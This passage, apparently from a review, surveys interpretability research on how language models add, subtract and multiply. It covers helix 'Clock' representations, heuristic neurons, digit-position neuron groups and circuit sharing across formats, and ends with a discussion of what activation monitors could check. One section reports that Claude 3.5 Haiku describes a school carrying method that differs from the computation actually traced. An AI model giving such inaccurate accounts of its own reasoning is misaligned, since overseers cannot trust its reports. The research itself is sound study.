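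Two numbers below 100 can add up to as much as 198, and 155 has the same position as 55 on all four circles. Their positions along the line in the helix can distinguish them.

The model then has to turn these positions into a score for each possible answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives a formula for this step in a small network. Applied to ordinary addition, the score of a candidate *c* is approximately

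score(*c*) = Σ A(*T*) · cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*T*), summed over the periods *T*,

where A(*T*) is the strength of the circle with period *T*. For the correct answer every cosine equals 1, so no other candidate scores higher.

If all four strengths are 1, the correct answer, 55, scores 4. Its neighbours 54 and 56 score 1.12, but 45 and 65 score 3.81 because they differ from 55 only on the period-100 circle. The strengths in a real model are not equal, but the example shows why a small disturbance is more likely to produce 45 or 65 than 54 or 56. Most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by 10.

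### Why adding angles takes multiplication

A network doesn't store an angle α directly. It stores the pair cos α and sin α, and the pair for the sum of two angles is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

For 17 and 38 on the period-10 circle, the cosines are −0.31 and 0.31, and both sines are −0.95. The cosine of the summed angle is then −0.10 − 0.90 = −1, and its sine is −0.29 + 0.29 = 0. These are the coordinates of the point at 180 degrees, where the digit 5 lies.

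These formulas multiply values from the two numbers, but the residual stream only adds. Adding the two pairs gives (0, −1.90), which points to 270 degrees, halfway between 252 and 288. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes this vector sum as the first step of a rival method, the Pizza algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues found in some small transformers in 2023. Doubling the halfway angle gives the direction of the answer, since 540 degrees is the same direction as 180. However, the vector shrinks as the two positions get further apart, and it is zero for opposite digits such as 7 and 2.

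Both methods need a nonlinear step after the two numbers are combined. In a language model, the MLPs are the natural place for this step.

### Attention carries and MLPs compute

The evidence that MLPs do the calculating predates the work on helices. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) gave GPT-J pairs of questions with different operands. They copied the output of one attention block or MLP at a time from one run into the other and measured how far the model's answer shifted. It shifted most when they copied the output of the first MLP at the operands' positions or, at the last position, the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20.

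Changing the operands usually changes the result too. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of sums that share a result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, to find where the model computes it. The effect of attention at the last position hardly changed, as expected if attention carries the operands. The late MLPs at that position accounted for 40.2 per cent of the combined effect of all MLPs when the results differed, but only 4.4 per cent when the results were the same, so their output must depend mainly on the result. Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA fine-tuned for arithmetic showed the same drop.

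The late MLPs matter much less when the model only has to look up a number given in the prompt. In GPT-J, their share was 8.7 per cent for questions such as how many apples Paul has.

Baeumel and colleagues have since found that attention blocks and MLPs have similarly distinct roles in GPT-NeoX-20B. They read token scores from the unfinished vector after every attention block and every MLP. Each operand became the top-scoring token after at least one attention block in nearly half of the sums. Neither operand appeared among the top tokens after any MLP.

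GPT-2 XL, an older model that gets at most 8 per cent of such sums right, did not show this division of labour. Its attention blocks and MLPs produced much the same intermediate predictions. The operands did reach the last position, so getting them there is not enough for accurate addition. The two models also differ greatly in size, so the comparison cannot show that the division of labour causes the better arithmetic.

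Stolfo and colleagues avoid this problem by following a single model through fine-tuning. They trained Pythia 2.8B on questions with three operands until it answered about 40 per cent correctly. As the model learned the task, the late MLPs' share of the effect rose from 13.5 to 24.7 per cent.

In 64 per cent of the sums given to GPT-NeoX-20B, only one of the two operands ever became the top-scoring token, although the answer depends on both. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model treats the operand that appears as the input to a function and gradually transforms the other into the result. But their method only detects information that already resembles an output token, so it could miss a second operand represented in another form, such as on a set of circles.

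*All for One* (2025) also locates the calculation at the last token, which receives information from the others. This account fits bare sums best. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that the small set of attention connections that carries the operands in a bare sum is not enough for word problems or computer code, which take more processing to interpret.

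### The addition circuit in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock algorithm in three models. Pythia 6.9B answered 77.2 per cent of sums of two numbers below 100 correctly, compared with 80.5 per cent for GPT-J and 98.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. All three struggled more with larger numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J most closely despite its lower accuracy, because its MLPs have a simpler design. They describe four stages, shown here for 17 + 38:

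1. GPT-J represents 17 and 38 as helices at their own token positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for 55.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert this helix into scores for the possible answers.

The main evidence is that GPT-J's vector at the last position comes to resemble the helix of the sum. When Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in an approximation of that vector built only from this helix, it restored much of the correct answer's score. At some layers, this approximation worked better with nine quantities than a general-purpose fit did with 27 dimensions.

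They then measured how few components were needed:

| Components of GPT-J | What they recover |
|---|---|
| 20 of 448 attention heads | 83.9% of the effect of patching all heads |
| 11 of 28 MLPs | 95% of the effect of patching all MLPs |
| 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total | Correct answers to 80% of the prompts |

The result in the last row was measured with all other neurons set to their average activation. The three percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to compare the importance of attention heads and MLPs. In separate patching experiments, single MLPs affected the answer more than most attention layers did, which shows that heads matter less than MLPs.

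Of the 20 heads, eleven carry the operands, and five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, pass the finished sum to the output. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, handle both operands and sum. To test this classification, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced each head's output with the helices that its role allows. The heads kept almost 80 per cent of their joint effect, and 70 per cent even without the mixed category.

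Path patching, a variant of activation patching, shows where the model moves from building the sum to writing it out. It lets a change in one component affect the final scores directly but blocks the change from affecting later components. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 had little direct effect on the scores, so most of their influence must pass through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, the direct effect was larger.

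Individual neurons show the same division. Their inputs vary in waves as the operands change, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Before layer 19, the waves mainly depend on 17 and 38 separately, and afterwards they mainly depend on the sum, 55. Replacing the real inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75 per cent of the performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark know which MLPs turn two helices into one in the third stage, but not how. They suspect that the MLPs use the identity for the cosine of a sum, but they could not find that operation in the model. Nanda and colleagues had the same difficulty with their much smaller network. The evidence for the Clock therefore comes from the form of the inputs and of the result. A model that produced the same helix in another way, such as with many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, could pass the same tests.

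The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, where the helix of the sum recovered less of the effect than in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this may be because Llama's MLPs have a different, gated design. They think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, and that the Clock may be one of several methods that a model uses at the same time. Models that split numbers into digits, such as Gemma 2, would also need extra steps to combine the digits.

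### One adder for numbers, months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues compared how Llama 3.1 8B computes ordinary sums with how it answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. The model adds in base 10 even for months, and reaches February through 6 + 8 = 14. They had expected it to rotate a circle of period 12, and the months do lie on such a circle at the position of the word "August".

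To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues looked for small parts of the last position's vector that they could swap between prompts with predictable results. For example, moving the starting month from "two months after October" into "six months after April" should make the model answer "April", which is six months after October. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month worked 93 per cent of the time and swapping the number of months worked 98 per cent of the time. Just after this MLP, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the result worked 85 per cent of the time. The MLP therefore seems to combine the starting month and the number of months into the result.

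The model can use a result from one task in another. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of 6 + 8 into a month question, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. Moving results from month questions into sums, as in the swap that made an ordinary sum come out as 14, produced the expected sum more than 60 per cent of the time, sometimes even when the model had named the wrong month.

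These swaps sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues identified circles with periods of at most 100, and the two numbers share a position on every one. They suggest that the model never represents the hundreds in month questions, where the sums are always small.

The model's mistakes also suggest that it uses ordinary addition. On questions up to 24 months ahead, Llama was always right when the sum was at most 12, but right only 55 per cent of the time when the answer fell in a later year. If the model were rotating around a 12-month circle, passing December should not affect its accuracy.

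Just 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP in layer 18, do most of that MLP's work on these tasks. Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons whose output overlaps most strongly with the part of the vector that holds the sum. They then switched off either these neurons or all the others in the same MLP:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons on | The 28 neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
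| Sums of two numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |

The rest of the network stayed intact, so the table does not show that 28 neurons can add on their own. Without them, the model still gets a quarter of the sums right, far more than it would by guessing. When only those 28 neurons were on, most of the additional errors involved two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues may have missed some neurons with long periods.

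The neurons form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster responds at intervals of its own period and writes to the circle with that period. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in the research, uses 6 + 8 as an example. For period 2, both numbers are even, so the sum is even. For period 5, the remainders 1 and 3 add up to 4. For period 10, 6 + 8 leaves a remainder of 4. The model solves these small problems in parallel.

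Within a cluster, each neuron pushes the vector in a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input. Their combined push points to the position of the sum. The cluster for period 2 has two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When Feucht and colleagues switched off this pair, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, which have the wrong parity. The short periods thus help separate numbers that lie close together on the long ones.

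Llama's gated MLPs may perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. Each neuron in such an MLP computes two values from the residual stream and multiplies them. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one value that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. For example, in one neuron of period 5, one value responds to starting hours divisible by 5, and the other responds when the number to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

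The identity for the cosine of a sum needs products of this kind. However, Feucht and colleagues only hypothesize about why the readings are split and do not show that the neurons implement the identity. In ordinary sums, both readings of all 28 neurons depend on both numbers.

The steering results are weaker than the swap results. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to find the circles, then used them to change the sum in the other tasks. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. This worked on average, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. Results varied between prompts, and steering mostly failed on "three months after January". Goodfire concedes that the large increase leaves its account incomplete. A change that large may affect the answer in ways that natural activations do not, whereas the swaps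 used activations from real prompts.

Swaps between weekday questions and sums work best if Monday counts as 5, but steering works best if Saturday counts as 0. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this mismatch. They did not study how the model converts 14 into February, and they examined only one model.

### Subtraction, multiplication and division

The Clock could subtract numbers by subtracting their angles. For 38 − 17, the period-10 circle gives 288 − 252 = 36 degrees, the position of 1, and the period-100 circle gives 136.8 − 61.2 = 75.6 degrees, the position of 21. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that GPT-J uses the helix of the first number when it computes *a* − 23, which it gets right 89.6 per cent of the time. But they did not trace how its MLPs produce the difference, and Feucht and colleagues did not examine questions that count backwards, such as four months before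 July.

Subtraction seems to follow a similar general route to addition. Baeumel and colleagues found that in GPT-NeoX-20B, attention also brings the operands of a subtraction to the last position, and the correct result appears only in late layers. On the larger numbers they tested, the model got 95 per cent of subtractions right and 79 per cent of additions.

Addition and subtraction use partly different neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* identifies separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in problems without carries. For example, copying the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 changes the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such a swap produced the intended answer in 51 per cent of additions and 49 per cent of subtractions. The 100 most informative neurons for addition and the 100 for subtraction overlapped by 19 per cent for the units, 9 per cent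 for the tens and 20 per cent for the hundreds. These overlaps are low, but far larger than two random sets of 100 neurons would have.

Models may also reuse a mechanism for counting down. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a small circuit, found in several models and tasks, that tracks how much remains before a target length. Counting down resembles repeated subtraction, but this circuit is not evidence of how a model solves 38 − 17 in one pass.

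Multiplication needs a different method, because adding the angles of 7 and 8 gives the last digit of their sum, 15, rather than their product, 56. The small network in *The Discrete-Log Clock* turns modular multiplication into addition by representing each number as its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number.

For example, 2⁷ leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, and 2³ equals 8. Adding the exponents gives 2¹⁰, which leaves a remainder of 1, the same as 7 × 8 = 56. The network can therefore multiply remainders by adding angles that represent exponents. This method does not carry over directly to ordinary multiplication in base 10, because no number has powers that end in each of the ten digits.

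The evidence on multiplication and division in language models is mostly about where the calculation happens. Stolfo and colleagues tested all four operations, so their finding that attention carries information about the numbers and MLPs compute the result covers these two, at least on average. For multiplication and division, Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5. GPT-J answered 80.0 and 97.8 per cent of these correctly, respectively, but the helix captured less of the useful information than a generic fit did. Using a fixed multiplier or divisor is also easier than combining two arbitrary numbers.

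Naganna and colleagues studied all four arithmetic operations in three Llama 3 models, writing each problem as a bare expression, a word problem and Python code. For each operation, many of the most influential neurons were the same in all three formats. They then took problems that a model solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures for addition and subtraction.

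Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But both runs involve the same operands, so the activations copied from the successful run may already contain the finished answer. If so, the repair shows that the later layers can output the answer, but doesn't explain why the failed run did not compute it. They also advise caution about their division results, because whole-number division produced too few different answers for a varied test.

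## Whether models follow an algorithm or combine many heuristics

The Clock algorithm is a single procedure that treats every pair of numbers alike. According to a rival account, models instead calculate by combining thousands of narrow heuristics. The two accounts are based on some of the same models and even the same kinds of neurons, so identifying evidence that could distinguish them takes some care.

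### Algorithms, heuristics and memorized answers

An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that gives the right answer for every input it covers. A heuristic applies only to some inputs and narrows down the answer without fully determining it. For example, two even numbers always have an even sum, which rules out half the possible answers. A memorized answer is a stored result for one problem, such as 402 for 147 + 255.

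Correct answers alone don't show whether a model follows an algorithm or combines heuristics. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both addition and "quus", an operation that returns the sum if both numbers are below 57 and returns 5 otherwise. Only a problem with a number of 57 or more, such as 68 + 57, can distinguish the two. For any finite set of test problems, some other rule gives the same answers as addition.

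Barman and colleagues also trained models on addition and found that accuracy was nearly perfect for numbers of the lengths used in training but collapsed for longer ones. The standard written method of addition works for any length, so these models had evidently not learned it. The result is compatible with the Clock algorithm, because a model that represents numbers as positions on a few circles can distinguish only a limited range of them.

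Experiments that remove parts of a model are more informative, since the three possibilities predict different damage:

| Mechanism | What one component handles | What its removal should damage |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | One step, used in every problem | Nearly all problems |
| Heuristics | One pattern, shared by many problems | Problems that fit the pattern |
| Memorized answers | One problem | That problem only |

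A model with billions of weights might have room to memorize every addition problem with a sum up to 999, so size alone doesn't rule out memorization. A table of these problems would have 500,500 entries, or about half as many if it ignored the order of the two numbers.

### Neurons that respond to number patterns

The case for heuristics comes mainly from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin and colleagues. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and report most of their results for Llama 3 8B. For each of the four basic operations, they collected 100 problems that the model answered correctly, such as 226 − 68 =. They then replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on a problem with a different answer, such as 21 + 17 =. They counted a component as important if this made the original answer, 158, less likely or the other problem's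 answer, 38, more likely.

The resulting circuit contains a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. To test it, the researchers set every component outside the circuit to its average activation. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every component set to its average scores 0.

A probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position and only from about layer 16 of 32, so the analysis covered the MLP neurons from that layer on. For each operation, keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5 per cent, was enough to preserve most of the circuit's performance. Roughly 45 per cent of the resulting 3,200 neurons were important for that operation alone.

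A neuron's input weights determine how strongly it activates, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found that many plots had simple shapes. For example, one neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the scores of number tokens in that range. A neuron that responds to a simple numerical pattern and raises the scores of matching answers is called a heuristic neuron. Some neurons instead respond to only one of the two numbers, and often pass on a feature for later layers to use.

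The researchers sorted the patterns into five types: a range of values, a remainder, a pattern of digits, two identical operands and, in division, a small set of results. To label a neuron, they compared the problems that activated it most with the problems that a given rule covers. If the two sets overlapped by more than 60 per cent, they gave the neuron that rule's label. They labelled 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons this way.

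That figure depends on which rules are on the list. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried the method with rules about single digits of the result, such as "ends in 6". It labelled only 66 of the 320 most important neurons for addition in Llama 3 8B. Yet a linear classifier that read all 320 could identify each digit of the result with over 90 per cent accuracy. Most of these neurons therefore carry information about digits without individually following a digit rule.

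### Four neurons and one subtraction

Since each neuron adds to the scores of the answers it favours, the outcome works like a vote. Take 226 − 68 again, and suppose that four neurons each add one point to every answer that fits their pattern. The first is the neuron from layer 24, and the other three are made-up examples of common types:

| Pattern | 158 | 168 | 148 | 153 | 156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
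| Result from 150 to 180 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 after division by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result from 120 to 160 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only 158 fits all four patterns, though no single neuron identifies it. If the last neuron did not activate, 158 would tie with 168 and 178, and without the neuron for even results, it would tie with 153. In the real model, thousands of neurons contribute by different amounts, so losing one usually changes little.

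Nikankin and colleagues considered two ways the vote could go wrong. Too few neurons might match the problem, or the matching neurons might support the right answer too weakly. For instance, a neuron for even first numbers might activate on most of them but not on 226. The researchers compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average. Those neurons gave the correct answer only slightly less total support, so weak support is at best a partial explanation of the errors.

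### Removing neurons and redirecting them

The removal experiments fit the prediction for heuristics best. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all neurons of one type, such as those for even first operands, accuracy on matching problems fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Memorized answers would not produce this pattern, because removing one should leave accuracy on similar problems unchanged.

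They also ran the reverse test, starting from a problem and removing neurons whose rules matched it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia 6.9B, which has saved versions from different stages of training, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage tested. The earliest was after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, when the model had only just become good at arithmetic. They found no sign that heuristics had replaced some earlier method.

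Du and colleagues disabled addition in Llama 3 8B with even fewer neurons. Switching off the 320 they had selected cut accuracy from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent, while switching off 320 random ones had no effect. They then tried to produce particular wrong answers. To turn 136 into 137, they switched off the 50 neurons most important for results ending in 6 and set the 50 most important for results ending in 7 to their usual level for such results. Such edits produced the intended last digit in 81 per cent of cases and the intended tens digit in 68 per cent, but the intended hundreds digit in only 39 per cent, even with 100 neurons.

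The same edits corrected 213 of the model's 388 wrong last digits. They are not a practical way to fix errors, because making them requires already knowing the correct digit.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of this research uses models with public weights, but Anthropic has studied one of its own commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how this model computes 36 + 59. The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute that has 30 million features instead of neurons. Few features are active at a time, and a feature is usually easier to interpret than a neuron. The researchers then traced which features activated which others on the way to the answer.

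Researchers found that a model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. The first only estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. On the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

The estimate can be rough because the last digit is exact. With an estimate of 92, the closest number ending in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, and the next closest is 85, which is 7 away. But if the estimate were below 90, the closest would be 85, and the answer would be 10 too low.

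Lindsey and colleagues compare the feature for "6 plus 9" to an entry in a memorized addition table for single digits. The model first recognizes particular combinations like this one and then groups them by result, because a feature that adds one contribution from each number and activates above a threshold cannot single out sums of 15 in one step. If such a feature activates for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, it must also activate for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, because both pairs of sums use the same four contributions.

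In related experiments on the same sum, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, and the model answered 98. The tens digit did not change, as expected if a separate path determines the answer's size. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, and no simple rule explains why the last digit became 1.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school: 6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1, then 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same two paths as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which is a different process from learning to add. Its explanation is a correct way to get 95, but isn't evidence of the method it used.

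The feature for "6 plus 9" also activates in text that contains no visible sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the volume appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The feature also activates in a table of astronomical observations, where the model predicts the minute an observation ends from its start and the length of earlier ones. A monitor that checks only for plus and equals signs would miss these calculations.

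This is one selected case in one model. The stand-in reproduces the original imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try. A carrying step could therefore be in a part of the computation they did not capture.

### Separate neurons for each digit position

In Claude, one path handles the last digit. The open models in *Modular Arithmetic* have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. To find the units group, for example, Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons with similar activations on 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both require 7 + 1 in the units place. These neurons also had to activate differently on sums that require a different addition in that place.

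If the groups are independent, swapping one group's activations between two sums should change only the corresponding digit of the answer. The table shows how often exactly that happened in additions without carries:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Answers that combined digits from the two sums in other ways gained little probability, so the groups are quite specific. But many swaps failed, especially in the largest model. In Llama 3 8B, the groups also took in about 60 per cent of a layer's MLP neurons on average, compared with the 1.5 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The swaps show that different neurons control different digits, but they don't isolate a minimal mechanism for each digit.

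Carries seem to be computed separately from the units digit. Baeumel and colleagues ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 and inserted the units group's activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the units group also controlled the carry, the answer should become 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose most, so the last digit changed but no carry was added to the tens. Like written addition, this arrangement divides numbers into columns, but in written addition the same step produces both the digit and the carry.

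The pattern is different in Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. When it is about to write the hundreds digit, most neurons in the relevant layers respond to the hundreds. A group of neurons that responds to the tens appears mainly in layers 28 to 31, perhaps to determine whether there is a carry, and there is no group for the units.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of these digit groups. In Llama 3 8B, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They examined only the 20 highest-ranking neurons per group in each layer and judged the patterns by eye, so they have not tested whether the heuristics are organized this way.

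### The same problem in symbols, words and code

A model with a single procedure for addition should use it however the problem is written. Naganna and colleagues found some of the same neurons at work in bare expressions, word problems and Python code, which fits this expectation. In Llama 3 8B, the answer became readable from layer 19 onwards in every format. The overlap between formats was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer and shrank as the researchers included less important ones.

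Although the three formats share neurons, Llama 3 8B's accuracy differed between them. On multiplications with answers below 1,000, it got 75 per cent right as bare expressions, 97 per cent as code and 65 per cent as word problems. Averaged over the four operations, only 31 per cent of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats, although the figure for addition was 54 per cent. For any two formats, the sets of labels overlapped by about 75 per cent, so most neurons kept roughly the same role.

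*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compares the circuits that five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families use to calculate 2 * 1 + 3, to calculate "two times one plus three", and to merely spell out the expression in words. The two calculations used similar circuits, but spelling out used a rather different one, even though its input was the same expression. The circuit therefore depends more on the task than on the notation.

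Kisako and colleagues also asked the models which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first. All the models except Gemma 2 2B did this well, but the circuit for calculating could not fully perform this task, nor could the circuit for this task perform the calculation. A step-by-step algorithm would have to determine the order of operations first. The researchers cautiously suggest that models may have no distinct step for this and may process several terms at once.

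In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ask whether shared neurons can predict success. They gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. For each model, they identified the 1 per cent of MLP neurons that contributed most in each format:

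| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 6.9% |

The overlaps are small but larger than the about 0.5 per cent expected between two random sets of this size. Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). In Italian, the correlation was 0.47, which is not statistically significant with 13 models.

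de Varda and colleagues then looked at individual problems and measured how much the neurons from the digit circuit contributed to each answer. When they contributed little, the answer was almost always wrong. When they contributed a lot, it was more likely to be right but still uncertain. A model can evidently bring its usual neurons to bear on a problem and still get it wrong.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this measure matched or outperformed two probes that the researchers had trained on problems written in digits to predict correctness. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, did as well as the circuit measure or better. Entropy accounted for 11.9 per cent of the variation in correctness in English and 20.4 per cent in Spanish, compared with 11.0 and 5.3 per cent for the circuit measure. The two measures overlap only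 partly, so each adds some information.

A circuit shared across several formats could implement either an algorithm or a set of heuristics. De Varda and colleagues note that their method identifies which neurons take part but not what they compute.

### Where the predictions differ

A neuron that activates when a result leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5 is consistent with both accounts. It could be one of thousands of separate rules, as Nikankin and colleagues propose, or one of several neurons that together cover the circle of period 5, as in the Clock account and like those Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. In either case, removing it would mainly reduce accuracy on sums whose results leave that remainder. The removal experiments are therefore stronger evidence against memorized answers than against the Clock.

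The accounts differ on how related the rules are. If each last digit had its own independent set of neurons, changing a final 0 into a 4 should be as easy as changing it into a 1. On a circle, close digits share much of their code. The results that Du and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B allow a check, with the distance between two digits counted the short way round the circle:

| Steps between old and new digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
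|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful edits, on average | 96% | 93% | 78% | 68% | 62% |

Changing 9 into 0 worked 99 per cent of the time and changing 0 into 9 worked 93 per cent of the time, although these digits would be at opposite ends if the digits were arranged in a line. Changing 0 into 4 worked only 30 per cent of the time. Du and colleagues noticed that distant digits were harder to exchange and thought the helix might explain it. For the tens digit, edits succeeded 77 per cent of the time when the old and new digits were both even or both odd, and 61 per cent otherwise. A circle of period 20, one of the periods Feucht and colleagues found, would have this effect. These patterns show that the neurons share a circular code, which is hard to explain with a collection of unrelated rules, but they do not show that the model adds by combining angles.

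The Clock also needs a representation of the whole sum before the vote, whereas neurons that went directly from patterns in the operands to answers would not. The swaps between month questions and ordinary sums favour the Clock on this point, because they moved a finished result from one task into another.

The heuristic neurons are further evidence for this, since many of them may be reading out a sum that the model has already computed, at least in part. A neuron that responds to the last digit of the result needs some information about that result in its input, so earlier components may have done much of the computation. Among the neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in all three formats, labels that describe the result far outnumber labels that describe the operands, by 1,813 to 491 for bare additions in Llama 3 8B. A neuron can have several labels, so these are not counts of neurons.

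The heuristic account better explains how models handle larger numbers. The Clock can distinguish 158 from 258 only by the linear component of the helix, whereas the neuron for results from 150 to 180 can separate them directly. Some of these range neurons may be parts of waves with much longer periods, but nobody has shown this. The heuristic account also covers multiplication and division, for which the Clock has no worked-out procedure.

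For addition of numbers up to three digits, the algorithm and heuristics accounts are more compatible than their names suggest. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, as Nikankin and colleagues say, and many of these patterns are parts of a regular circular code. Claude combines an exact last digit from one path with a rough size from the other, much as the Clock algorithm combines short and long periods. No evidence supports the claim that these models do written addition column by column within a single forward pass.

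### What a monitor could check

If a model added numbers digit by digit, as people do on paper, a monitor could read each digit and carry from the activations, recompute them and find the step that went wrong. A model using the Clock algorithm would have at least one similar checkpoint, the representation of the sum before the late layers convert it into output scores. A monitor could compare that sum with the number the model writes, which would catch mistakes in the final conversion but not a sum that was already wrong.

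When thousands of neurons jointly determine an answer, the calculation has no single point of failure, and the model often gets the answer right even without a whole type of neuron. This also makes errors harder to locate, because a wrong answer can result from many slightly weak contributions, none of them unusual by itself. Counting active heuristic neurons would be misleading in Llama 3 8B, where failed problems had more matching neurons than successful ones.

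A monitor could use digit groups to check the units, tens and hundreds separately. But the carry does not seem to be in those groups, so the monitor could miss a lost carry even if every group looked correct. The result from number words suggests the cruder check of flagging calculations in which the usual arithmetic neurons contribute little. That would catch calculations where the model fails to use its normal circuit, but not those where the normal circuit produces a wrong number.

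## Where calculations go wrong and what kinds of error result

A wrong figure can come from a mistake in the arithmetic, but also from a mistake before or after it. Suppose a doctor prescribes 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 24 kg. The correct dose is 15 × 24 = 360 mg, and a model could get it wrong in three ways:

| Error | What the model writes | How a reader could notice |
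|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 15 × 24 = 350, so give 350 mg | Redo the multiplication |
| Set-up error | 15 × 53 = 795, so give 795 mg (the weight is in pounds) | Check the inputs against the prescription |
| Copying error | 15 × 24 = 360, so give 630 mg | Compare the two figures |

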